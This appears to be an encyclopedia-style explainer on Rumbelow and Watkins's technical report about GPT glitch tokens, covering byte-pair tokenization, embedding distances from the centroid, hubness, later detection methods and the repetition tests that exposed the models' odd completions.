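# “SolidGoldMagikarp II”: Rumbelow and Watkins's technical report on GPT glitch tokens

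## Tokens, embeddings and the discovery of the glitch tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, is a technical report on glitch tokens, which are entries in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT language models that the models could not repeat on request. Their responses instead included evasions, different words and insults. The report appeared on the forum LessWrong on 6 February 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins did the work in January 2023 at SERI-MATS, a training programme for people entering AI alignment research.

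*SolidGoldMagikarp II* is the second of three posts. The first, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), appeared the evening before. It announced the discovery, described the method that led to it and presented the strangest of the models' answers. The second post lists the prompts the authors used and reports how far the tokens lie from the average token and how often three older models repeated the strings. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* followed on 14 February and explains where the strings came from, but not why they cause trouble.

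Rumbelow and Watkins mostly wrote "anomalous" or "weird" tokens. The term "glitch tokens" came out of the online discussion and stuck. Raemon and CronoDAS (2023), in *Glitch Tokens*, a topic page on the AI Alignment Forum, define them as tokens that cause anomalous output. Both the definition and the category are loose. By the third post, Rumbelow and Watkins had an "imperfect" list of 140 tokens and had trouble deciding where to end it.

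### How the vocabulary came about

A GPT model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these units, each with its own index number. A common word is usually one token, which includes the space in front of the word, so many of the strings below begin with a space. A rare word is split into several tokens.

OpenAI's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, the smallest units in which computers store text, and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of writing. It joins that pair into a new unit, adds the unit to the vocabulary, and repeats the process.

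Suppose the whole sample is "hat, hat, hats, cat". The pair a–t occurs four times, more than any other, so the first merge makes "at". The most frequent pair is then h–at, which occurs three times, so the second merge makes "hat". The two remaining pairs occur once each. If the program merges c–at into "cat", the sample then contains "at" only inside longer tokens. "At" still stays in the vocabulary, because byte-pair encoding never removes tokens.

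For GPT-2, OpenAI started with the 256 possible bytes, ran 50,000 merges and added one end-of-document marker, which makes 50,257 tokens. It kept the same vocabulary for GPT-3. The research group EleutherAI reused it for its open model GPT-J, adding 143 dummy entries to reach 50,400, which divides more conveniently. Rumbelow and Watkins expected GPT-4 to use the same vocabulary too, but OpenAI gave that model a new, larger one.

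GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-3 share a vocabulary, which made the investigation possible. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so nobody outside the company could search them. But a suspicious token found in GPT-2 or GPT-J has the same index in GPT-3, so anyone could paste it into a GPT-3 prompt and see what happened.

Leftovers from merging are easy to spot in the real token list. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that some of their odd tokens were contained in others, and sorted them into fourteen nested families. For example, 'Nitrome' (index 42066) is inside ' TheNitrome' (42089), which is inside ' TheNitromeFan' (42090). The index numbers follow the order of the merges, so ' TheNitromeFan' was created immediately after ' TheNitrome'. This would be expected if ' TheNitrome' hardly ever occurred in the sample without "Fan" after it, because the longer pair would then be about as frequent as the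 token just created, and would be merged next. A family from a web shop has three consecutive tokens, 'oreAndOnline', 'InstoreAndOnline' and 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' (40240 to 40242).

When the tokenizer splits new text, it applies the merges in the same order. Wherever the full username appears, it merges the fragment ' TheNitrome' into the longer token ' TheNitromeFan'. A model could therefore train on thousands of pages containing that username and still almost never receive the fragment as a token. Similarly, ' practitioner' and ' practitioners' are both tokens, so ' practition' appears as a token in little besides misspellings and words broken across lines.

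### Embeddings, centroids and distance

Besides the index number that labels each token, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its calculations. The list has 768 numbers in GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT2-xl, the largest (the second post mistakenly gives 1,400), and 4,096 in GPT-J. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens used in similar ways tend to end up with similar lists.

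If each token's embedding had two numbers instead of 768, one could draw it as a point on paper. For example, ' cat' might be at (0, 0), ' seven' at (8, 0), ' eight' at (0, 8) and the odd string ' attRot' at (4, 4). The centroid is the average of the points, taken one coordinate at a time. The first coordinates add up to 12, as do the second, and 12 divided by four is 3, so the centroid is at (3, 3).

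Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, calculated by squaring the difference in each coordinate, adding the squares and taking the square root. The distance to the centroid is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, for ' attRot', about 4.2 for ' cat', and about 5.8 for both ' seven' and ' eight'. The calculation for a real model is the same, but with 768 or more squares to add.

A group of tokens also has a centroid. For ' seven' and ' eight', it is their average, (4, 4), which is exactly where ' attRot' lies, so the token nearest the middle of these number words has nothing to do with numbers. Rumbelow and Watkins encountered something similar.

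### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident while building a method for finding the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen word. They took the idea from research on image recognition, where researchers can start with random pixels and adjust them step by step until a network assigns the highest possible probability to "goldfish". The resulting image shows what the network has learned about goldfish, and it may show mostly water.

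Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between ' cat' and ' dog'. There are points halfway between their embeddings, however, so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings and added constraints to keep the result near real tokens. This works only if neighbouring embeddings have related meanings. To check that, they grouped the vocabulary using k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats until little changes. Most of the groups made sense, or nearly did, and many came back when they started from different random centres.

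To see what a group was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest its centre. The same few strings, such as control characters, ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan' and 'cloneembedreportprint', kept turning up in run after run for groups with nothing in common. Usually the string did not belong to the group, although it was the token nearest the group's centre.

In GPT2-small and GPT-J, many of the glitch tokens lay near the centroid of the whole vocabulary's embeddings, while in GPT2-xl they tended to lie far from it. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, close to the origin. In GPT-J, ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is about 0.06 from the centroid, compared with about 1.0 for the average token. This largely explains why such strings turned up near the averages of groups of other tokens. The second post describes ordinary tokens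 as spread over a kind of shell, and the average of several points on a shell falls inside it, where these strings were.

Rumbelow and Watkins then searched the web for the strings and learned little, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat them. Over many attempts, it consistently gave back ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as "distribute", ' TheNitromeFan' as "182" and ' guiActiveUn' as "reception". ' Smartstocks' came back first as "Followers" and a couple of weeks later as "406". After that, ChatGPT stopped after the opening quotation mark. Because OpenAI was changing ChatGPT from day to day and offered no settings to keep it fixed, they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions, whose completions were much stranger.

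Some of these tokens had attracted attention before. In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, multiplied every token embedding in GPT-2-small with every other. Nearly every token scores highest against itself, but a few scored higher against another token, often 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline'. Many of these unusual tokens had embeddings close together. The researcher guessed that the model had put strings there that were common in the tokenizer's sample but of no use for the text GPT-2 trained on. This guess contained most of the explanation that Rumbelow and Watkins later gave. They also asked models to repeat the strings, and discovered that the models behaved abnormally.

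### Where the strings came from

With readers' help, Rumbelow and Watkins traced the origins of most of the listed tokens within about a week of the first post. Several are usernames from Reddit's r/counting forum, where members count upwards together, one number per post. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces these to the forum's "Hall of Counters", a table of its most prolific members. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are both usernames in the table, and the token ' davidjl' comes from a third, davidjl123.

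'TPPStreamerBot' comes from Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which a crowd of viewers steered a single video game by typing commands. The person who went by SolidGoldMagikarp was also part of that scene. Ten tokens come from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets, and some of them appear in its saved-game files. 'quickShip', 'inventoryQuantity' and the 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' family come from the code behind a web shop, where Rumbelow and Watkins found them attached to a listing for an ivory-coloured dress.

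Another cluster comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. ' Leilan', ' Mechdragon' and ' Skydragon' are characters or series of characters in it, and 'uyomi' and 'aterasu' are the ends of the deity names Tsukuyomi and Amaterasu. A reader called DKPL traced ' サーティワン', Japanese for "thirty-one", to a dungeon in the game that Baskin-Robbins once sponsored, which was full of puns on the ice-cream chain's 31 flavours.

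Most of these sources are extremely repetitive. A log file or a counting thread can contain the same string thousands of times, and byte-pair encoding chooses what to merge by frequency alone. The clearest examples are strings of "ÃÂ", which typically appear when text is saved in one character encoding and opened in another. The vocabulary includes them at lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 characters, as if each merge had joined two copies of the previous string.

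Rumbelow and Watkins had no clue where '?????-?????-' came from, and the origin of two other tokens was disputed. ' petertodd' and ' gmaxwell' are almost certainly the online handles of two Bitcoin developers, Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. Maxwell commented on the first post, introducing himself as "apparently one of the GPT3 basilisks", and guessed how the two handles had got into the vocabulary. Later commenters challenged his guess. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* concludes that "No one really knows", which seems fair, and the general explanation does not depend on who was right.

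### The first explanation

Rumbelow and Watkins first attributed the glitch tokens' behavior to a mismatch between two sets of text. OpenAI built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web, but trained the models on more carefully selected text. Shop code, game logs and counting threads may have been in the first set and missing from the second. The vocabulary would then contain tokens that almost never appeared in the model's training text, so the model "doesn't know what to do" when one appears in a prompt.

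They called this possible and partial. At the time they inferred it from what the strings looked like, because OpenAI had released neither the tokenizer's sample nor the full training text, and they could not count anything. Their own data support a better argument. The fifty tokens nearest GPT-J's centroid include thirteen unreadable characters, with ' SolidGoldMagikarp' in their midst. Rumbelow and Watkins took the characters for special or control characters, but the index numbers identify them as the thirteen byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. They are in the vocabulary only because byte-pair encoding starts from all 256 bytes, and no properly encoded training text could have included them.

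It is safer to say that the glitch tokens hardly ever appeared in GPT's training data than that they never did. Brady Pelkey, a colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins, looked into ' petertodd' and concluded that GPT "definitely has read petertodd.org". A commenter under the second post asked a GPT-3 model for words associated with 'gmaxwell' and got cryptocurrency, blockchain and Bitcoin. The same question about ' SolidGoldMagikarp' produced disperse, allocate and circulate, which suggests that the model had learned something about Maxwell and nothing about the Reddit user. The nested fragments can be explained without a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's, since the tokenizer merges them into longer tokens whatever the training text contains.

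Later work supports the main idea. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of many models' tokenizers, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace glitch tokens to the same disconnect between creating the tokenizer and training the model. The problem also continued after GPT-3. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) relayed new examples from two Chinese models. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted in February 2023 that they had no good argument for why a neglected token should end up near the centroid.

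## Finding candidates by distance from the centroid

This search needs only a model's embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token. Rumbelow and Watkins could therefore run it on GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J, whose weights anyone can download, but not on GPT-3. For GPT2-small the steps are:

1. Load the matrix, which has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers.
2. Average the rows to get the centroid c.
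3. For each token's embedding e, calculate the Euclidean distance d = ‖e − c‖.
4. Sort the tokens by d.
5. Read both ends of the list and pick out strings that don't look like words or parts of words.

The first four steps take seconds, but the fifth requires judgement. Rumbelow and Watkins called their search "somewhat ad hoc". They found 374 candidates and kept 133 after prompting.

Each model's embeddings have their own scale, so a distance of 1.5 means different things in different models. Dividing each distance by the average token's distance makes them comparable.

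| Model | Mean distance | Glitch token | Its distance | Share of the mean | End of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.391 | ' externalToEVA' | 1.531 | 0.45 | nearest |
| GPT2-xl | 1.838 | 'rawdownload' | 3.340 | 1.82 | farthest |
| GPT-J | 1.003 | ' attRot' | 0.062 | 0.06 | nearest |

' TheNitrome' appears in the lists for both GPT-2 models, at 0.45 times the mean distance from the centroid in GPT2-small and 1.81 times in GPT2-xl, so the reversal isn't due to the choice of examples. The tokens listed as closest to the centroid in GPT2-xl are some of the most common in English, such as ' It', ' That', ' been' and the full stop. Looking for odd tokens near the centroid, which works in GPT2-small, would therefore have failed in GPT2-xl.

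Only a minority of the entries at the suspicious ends are strings like ' TheNitrome'. Of the 21 tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins print as nearest the centroid in GPT2-small, 18 are single bytes, mostly control characters. The carriage return is one of them, and the tab is among the farthest tokens in GPT2-xl. Their presence is probably not an error in the method, even though both are common in real files. Land and Bartolo later found that every ASCII control character except the newline appears untrained in GPT-2, and they suspect that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that isn't applied to users' input.

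### Glitch tokens in the wrong place

Looking only at the tokens closest to the centroid misses some glitch tokens, even in the models where this method works. In GPT2-small, four strings of the same odd kind are among the farthest tokens: 'soDeliveryDate' (5.413), 'inventoryQuantity' (5.228), 'natureconservancy' (5.124) and 'isSpecialOrderable' (4.997).

The other tokens at the far end of the GPT2-small list may be a clue to why the four distant strings are there. They include 'theless', 'enegger' and 'lihood', which are the ends of "nevertheless", "Schwarzenegger" and "likelihood". A model can predict such a token almost perfectly from the one before it. A piece of shop code that always follows the same other piece would be just as predictable. If that is the reason, GPT-2 did see 'soDeliveryDate' in training, but in only one setting. Nobody can check this conjecture without OpenAI's training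 text, but it suggests that tokens never seen in training and tokens seen only in one fixed place end up at opposite ends of the list.

### Hubness

Rumbelow and Watkins also searched near a few word fragments, such as ' newcom', that GPT-3 kept producing when they asked it to repeat glitch tokens. They listed the tokens closest to these fragments in the three open models. The lists were full of glitch tokens, but so were nearly all the lists they then made for other tokens. The glitch tokens seemed to be "closer to everything than anything else is".

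A commenter, justin_dan, identified this as hubness. In two or three dimensions, each point in a collection is among the k nearest neighbours of a similar number of other points. As the number of dimensions grows, these counts become increasingly uneven, and a few points, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Under certain assumptions, justin_dan added, the hubs should be the points nearest the centroid.

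The figures in the table show why. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the directions from the centroid to two unrelated tokens are roughly at right angles. By Pythagoras, tokens at distances r and s from the centroid are then about √(r² + s²) apart. In GPT-J, two ordinary tokens are each about 1.003 from the centroid and so about 1.42 from each other, while an ordinary token and ' attRot' are only about 1.00 apart. So ' attRot' is nearer to each of two ordinary tokens than they are to one another, unless they are closely related. In GPT2-small, the same calculation gives about 4.80 between two ordinary tokens and 3.72 between an ordinary token and ' externalToEVA'.

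For GPT2-xl the result is reversed. Ordinary tokens are 2.60 apart and 3.81 from 'rawdownload', so 'rawdownload' should not be a hub. But Rumbelow and Watkins used cosine distance for these lists. Cosine distance compares the directions of two embeddings from the origin and ignores their lengths, so the calculation doesn't carry over directly.

In practice, finding a glitch token next to an ordinary word is no evidence that the two have anything to do with each other.

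### Why the tokens end up there

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that the glitch tokens' embeddings had stayed near their starting values. Embeddings start as random numbers, and a token that never appears in training might keep its original ones. Watkins replied that this had been ruled out, but the second post still lists it as a possibility and adds that different starting values could explain the differences between models.

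Whether Armstrong was right depends on the model. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl have tied embeddings, meaning that the same matrix represents tokens on input and scores the possible next tokens on output. The model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step of training, so every row of the matrix changes, including the rows for tokens that never occur. The Redwood researcher's finding that some odd tokens scored higher against another token than against themselves also indicates that something had moved these tokens in a common direction. Independent random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each should score far higher against itself than against any other.

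GPT-J is different because it keeps separate matrices for input and output. Land and Bartolo explain that if a token never appears in the training text, its input embedding gets no correction from that text. Only weight decay can change it. This is a common training rule that shrinks all the weights it applies to by a small fraction at each step. The embedding therefore either stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero. The average of some 50,000 ordinary embeddings is also likely to be small, since they point in many directions and partly cancel out. This gives a reason, which Rumbelow and Watkins lacked, to expect neglected tokens near the centroid, at least in a model like GPT-J. It also partly supports their first guess, which they had dropped, that glitch tokens have the smallest embeddings. When Land and Bartolo ranked GPT-J's tokens by the length of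 their input embeddings, ' attRot' and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' were both among the shortest 2 per cent.

More recent models show the same pattern. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured embedding lengths in four open models from 2026. Several of the models have padding rows, which are extra rows at the end of the embedding matrix that no text maps to. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the padding rows have a median length of 0.228, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. The embeddings of the thirteen bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 are practically the same length as the padding rows. In all four models, those thirteen were the only non-ASCII bytes that looked untrained.

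Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed an explanation based on tied embeddings. Such an explanation could work as follows. After each prediction, basic gradient descent changes a token's row in the output matrix by −η(p − y)h, where h is the model's final internal state, p is the probability it gave the token, y is 1 if the token was the correct answer and 0 if not, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. For a token that never occurs, y is always 0, so every change is a small step in the direction of −h. The same internal states determine the changes for all such tokens, so the tokens drift together, away from the average h. With tied embeddings, this drift also moves their input embeddings, even though the model never received them as input.

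The commenter nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-J's matrices are untied. Tying therefore can't explain why GPT-J's glitch tokens are near its centroid, so the separate explanation above is necessary.

Tying also doesn't explain why GPT2-small and GPT2-xl differ, since both are tied. It predicts that the neglected tokens will form a cluster, and the distances fit that prediction. The 21 nearest tokens in GPT2-small all lie between 1.530 and 1.538 from the centroid, and the 20 farthest in GPT2-xl lie between 3.321 and 3.340. But tying doesn't predict whether the cluster will be inside or outside the shell of ordinary tokens. From the smaller model to the larger, the cluster's distance from the centroid more than doubles while the average token's distance falls by almost half, so an explanation has to cover both changes. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested looking at checkpoints, which are copies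 of a model saved at intervals during training, to find out how GPT2-xl's training had differed.

### Land and Bartolo's indicators

Land and Bartolo avoid the problem by measuring from tokens that are almost certainly untrained instead of from the average of all tokens. Examples include placeholders that developers reserve for later use, rows beyond the end of the vocabulary, and the impossible UTF-8 bytes. GPT-J's 143 dummy entries are also such tokens, but Rumbelow and Watkins removed them from their lists as clutter.

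Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer by turning each token into text and tokenizing that text again. If the same token doesn't come back, they set it aside because no ordinary input can produce it. They also set aside tokens that are fragments of characters, which they can't put into a test prompt. The next step depends on the model.

For a model with tied embeddings, they average the rows of the known unused tokens to get a reference vector u. They then calculate the cosine distance of every other row E from it:

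C = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

The result is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A low value suggests that a token is under-trained, because neglected tokens drift in a shared direction. It no longer matters whether the cluster is inside or outside the shell, and looking for low values found under-trained tokens in both GPT-2 Medium and GPT2-xl.

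For a model with untied embeddings, they use the length of the input embedding, ‖E‖, which is its distance from the origin. Short embeddings are suspicious for the reason given for GPT-J. This version needs no reference tokens.

Hubness puts glitch tokens among the neighbours of ordinary words, whatever the words mean. A search that starts from an untrained token still works, because that token's neighbours are other glitch tokens. In GPT-J, two tokens that are each about 0.06 from the centroid can be at most about 0.12 apart, while ordinary tokens are about 1.00 away from both.

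Land and Bartolo also tested whether using the centroid would improve their results. They subtracted the average embedding from every row before calculating the cosine distance, and compared how many of the top-ranked tokens failed a prompting test. With the subtraction, the number rose from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B, fell from 306 to 302 in Command R and stayed at 49 in GPT-2 Medium. They kept the simpler formula, which omits the subtraction.

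Their best evidence comes from OLMo v1.7, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Because its training data is public, they could count how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data, which was impossible for GPT-2 and GPT-3. All their indicators followed these counts closely over ten orders of magnitude, not only for rare tokens. They then ran the prompting test, which checks whether the model gives a token less than a 1 per cent chance when prompted to repeat it, on 49,575 tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the 993 tokens (2 per cent) that the indicator ranked as most suspicious confirmed 175 of these, or about 92 per cent.

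The result depends on how developers train the model. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay on its embeddings, so untrained input embeddings did not shrink towards zero, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output matrix instead. In EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and Pythia models, weight decay affects only the tokens in use at each step. Their untrained embeddings are short but not close to zero, though length is still a good guide to which tokens are untrained. For tied models, which use the same matrix for input and output, researchers have to choose the reference tokens by hand.

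### Later methods

Some developers now prepare the reference tokens in advance. *MUTANT* (2025), a paper on tokenizers for several languages, describes adding dummy tokens to a small tied model before training and using their average as the reference vector. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for program code, reserves three tokens in each model for the same purpose. Preparing tokens this way removes the guesswork about which tokens are untrained, but only for people who train their own models.

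Developers who have the training text can find candidates without using embeddings. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a 120-billion-parameter model, recommends counting every token in the corpus before training starts. The model's developers found that many of its 131,072 tokens never occurred in the corpus. These included the native digits of several Indian scripts, tab indentation and Windows line endings, which begin with the carriage return that appears untrained in GPT-2. Earlier clean-up of the code had erased them.

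Outsiders still have to work from the weights, and Zhang and colleagues found that embedding length is only a limited guide to a token's frequency. In Qwen3.5-9B, length increases with frequency up to tokens that make up about one in 180,000 of the text, then falls from 0.96 to 0.79 for the most frequent tokens. Untrained rows still stand out, with a length of about 0.20. But the shorter of two trained embeddings may belong to the more common token, and the frequency at which length starts to fall differs between models. The close match that Land and Bartolo found over the whole range in OLMo therefore doesn't hold for all models.

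Another group of methods looks for glitch tokens by what the model does with them. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy of its next prediction:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P(v) is the probability that the model gives it. H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when the probability is spread over many tokens. Calculating H for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so the program starts from one token and calculates how H changes as that token's embedding moves. It uses this to estimate H for the 32 nearest tokens, calculates the actual H for the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from whichever has the highest actual H. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays local.

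Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten models by counting the glitch tokens among each method's first 1,000 guesses. GlitchMiner averaged 612, Land and Bartolo's indicators 554, and GlitchHunter, an earlier method that looks for clusters of embeddings, 41. The results varied widely between models. On Llama-2-7B, GlitchMiner found 319 and the indicators 100, but on Llama-3.1-8B the indicators found 664 and GlitchMiner 568. The test also favours GlitchMiner somewhat, because it counts any token the model fails to repeat, even if the cause isn't a lack of training. The indicators need only one pass over the matrix, while GlitchMiner runs the model throughout the search.

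With enough computing time, one can skip the search for candidates and test every token. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. At least one of the three tasks failed for 11.86 per cent of tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and 17.17 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Land and Bartolo typically found severe under-training in 0.1 to 1 per cent of a vocabulary. Much of the gap probably comes from *GlitchPatch*'s broader definition of a glitch token. A model receives a token as a single unit, not as letters, so it can miscount the characters of a word that appeared millions of times in its training data.

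## Testing candidates and interpreting the failures

An odd string near the centroid is only a candidate. To find out whether a model had trouble with it, Rumbelow and Watkins asked the model to repeat it. This test doesn't require the model's weights, so they could run it on GPT-3, and on its whole vocabulary instead of only the strings they had noticed.

### The vocabulary sweep

Rumbelow and Watkins put each of the 50,257 tokens into a "Please repeat" prompt and sent it to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring next token. They then automatically compared each completion with its token, ignoring quotation marks and capitalization. The vast majority matched, although the model sometimes spelled a token out with hyphens between the letters. That left a few thousand suspect tokens.

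Rumbelow and Watkins split the suspect tokens into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to copy each list as accurately as possible. This left 374 tokens. Testing many tokens together is quick but can produce false positives. Martin Fell, who later searched newer OpenAI models for glitch tokens, found that some ordinary tokens began to behave like glitch tokens when he kept using glitch tokens in the same conversation.

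Rumbelow and Watkins called 133 of the 374 tokens "truly weird" and the other 241 "merely confused". The second group is mostly word endings. ChatGPT returned 'ysics' as "physics", 'bsite' as "website" and 'ignty' as "sovereignty". It could produce these fragments, but rarely on their own. The mistakes show that it had learned which word each fragment belongs to, whereas "distribute" has no obvious connection with ' SolidGoldMagikarp'.

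The groups are not sharply separated. ' Leilan' and 'aterasu' are on both the second post's list of merely confused tokens and the first post's list of weird ones. Rumbelow and Watkins also sorted the tokens partly by how strange the answers were, concentrating on tokens that made ChatGPT stall or hallucinate, or that led davinci-instruct-beta to produce something "insulting, sinister or bizarre". The bizarre answers are therefore partly a result of this selection, and the 133 tokens can't be used to estimate how often a neglected token produces a bizarre answer.

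The posts give several other totals because the list kept changing. Rumbelow and Watkins published detailed GPT-3 results for their original set of 73 tokens and used 85 in the test described next. The list in the first post grew from 133 to 141 as they added new finds. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* uses 140.

### The three-shot test

Unlike davinci-instruct-beta, GPT-2 and GPT-J had no training in following instructions. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave these models the same requests, they almost never repeated a glitch token. That says little about the tokens, since a model without this training may continue a request in any number of ways. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to a three-shot prompt, which shows three completed examples and leaves the fourth for the model to finish:

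```
'Turntable' > 'Turntable'
' expectation' > ' expectation'
'215' > '215'
'EStreamFrame' >
```

The examples include a capitalised word, a lower-case word with a leading space, and a number. Rumbelow and Watkins ran the prompt with 85 glitch tokens, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | Words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
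|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more useful comparison because GPT-J repeated all of them, which shows that it can copy a string it has never seen. The tokenizer splits such a string into short, common pieces, which the model can copy one at a time, but a glitch token reaches the model as a single unfamiliar piece.

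Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that being close to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. Consistent with this, GPT2-xl, whose glitch tokens lie far from the centroid, repeated more than twice as many as either of the other models. One of those, GPT-J, is much bigger than GPT2-xl, so bigger models don't always do better.

But besides size and distance, GPT-J differs from GPT2-xl in having untied embeddings, which a commenter expected to make rare tokens harder to repeat. In a tied model, passing a token's vector through largely unchanged can raise that token's score. GPT-J has to learn the connection between a token's input and output vectors, which it can't do for a token that never appears in its training data.

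GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are easier to compare because both have tied embeddings. The smaller model is worse at copying in general, but the gap between 82 and 98 words is too small to account for the gap between 18 and 43 glitch tokens. Distance from the centroid could be the reason, but so could anything else that differs between models more than ten times apart in size. A better test would check whether the tokens nearest the centroid fail most often within a single model. Rumbelow and Watkins promised to explore the correlation "soon", but the third post, on the strings' origins, doesn't return to it.

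### Land and Bartolo's check

Land and Bartolo use a stricter test. They give the model three prompts that make the token as easy as possible to repeat. The first describes a device that copies its input and shows the token going in and coming out 19 times. The second gives an example in which the answer begins by repeating the phrase being asked about, then asks what the token means. The third just repeats the token many times.

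For each prompt, they let the model generate three tokens and record the probability of the target token t at each position. They then take the highest of the nine values:

p = max P(t), over 3 prompts × 3 positions

Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed under-trained if its probability stays below 1 per cent whenever the model is asked to repeat it. Suppose a token's probability peaks at 30 per cent, while a different token always gets 40. At temperature 0 the model never repeats the first token, so that token fails Rumbelow and Watkins's test every time, but Land and Bartolo don't count it as under-trained.

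Of the 2 per cent of tokens whose embeddings looked most suspicious, this check confirmed 49 in GPT-2 Medium, 67 in GPT2-xl and 200 in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo attribute GPT-J's high number to its training text, which probably differs more from the text used to build the tokenizer. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' was confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. This is another reason not to attribute GPT-J's poor three-shot result to distance. The GPT-2 results also don't suggest that the larger model handles these tokens better, but Land and Bartolo tested GPT-2 Medium rather than GPT2-small, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

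The 1 per cent rule can be wrong in both directions. AI21's Jamba model was clearly trained with its start-of-text marker, which nevertheless reached a probability of only about one in 100 million in the check, presumably because the marker appears only as input and the model never has to predict it. Land and Bartolo also warn that tokens that narrowly escape confirmation can still cause errors in normal use.

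To test models with secret weights, they asked the models to reformat Python code without changing the "passwords" in it, which contained suspected glitch tokens. OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o got many of the passwords wrong.

### Kinds of failure

Rumbelow and Watkins gave davinci-instruct-beta twelve versions of the request, which differed in word order, the position of "please" and the type of quotation mark. These are examples of the main kinds of failure:

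| Failure | String to repeat | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 'StreamerBot' | variations on "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | 'StreamerBot' | "You're a jerk." |
| Substitution | ' DevOnline' | "dog" |
| Truncation | 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' | "'Buyable' is a word" |
| Another glitch token | 'EStreamFrame' | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |

These categories describe completions rather than types of token, since 'StreamerBot' led to both an evasion and an insult. Some completions fit two categories. For example, the model once gave "TPP practition" for 'TPPStreamerBot', which keeps the beginning of the string and adds another glitch token.

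Truncation is related to the nested families of tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins write the shop family as Buyable[Inst[[oreAnd]Online]], where each pair of brackets encloses a string that is also a token. They observed that ChatGPT would repeat a long string as far as the first glitch token inside it and then stop. Given "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", it would repeat "Buyable" and stop before 'InstoreAndOnline'.

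This is surprising because the model has no access to the letters inside a token. To produce "Buyable", it must have learned something about how the string begins. So at least some of these tokens must have appeared in training, unless the model learned the connection some other way. Truncation was also unusually consistent for 'rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint', where all twelve versions of the request produced the same shortened string.

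Rumbelow and Watkins also drew a graph of which glitch tokens led to which others, using the first 80 or so that they tested. The links don't have to go both ways. A request for '龍喚士' could produce ' Dragonbound', but a request for ' Dragonbound' always produced "Deity". So the model could write the word "Dragonbound", but not when asked for it. This doesn't prove that it produced the glitch token, because a model can also spell the same word using smaller tokens, and the text of a completion doesn't show which it did.

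### The fragment ' newcom'

The word fragment ' newcom' kept appearing in the completions. For example, davinci-instruct-beta answered a request for ' TheNitrome' with "You can't repeat back the string ' newcom'." Testing 133 tokens with twelve requests each takes 1,596 prompts, many of which Rumbelow and Watkins ran several times. They estimated that about 15 per cent of the completions included ' newcom'. The fragments 'slaught', 'senal' and 'volunte' also recurred, but much less often.

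' newcom' isn't a glitch token, and the models repeat it without difficulty. A commenter suggested that it came from stemming, which prepares text for search engines by cutting words down to their roots, so "newcomer" becomes "newcom" and "volunteer" becomes "volunte". Another replied that it's easy to see how such fragments became tokens. The puzzle is why GPT-3 produced them when asked for completely different strings.

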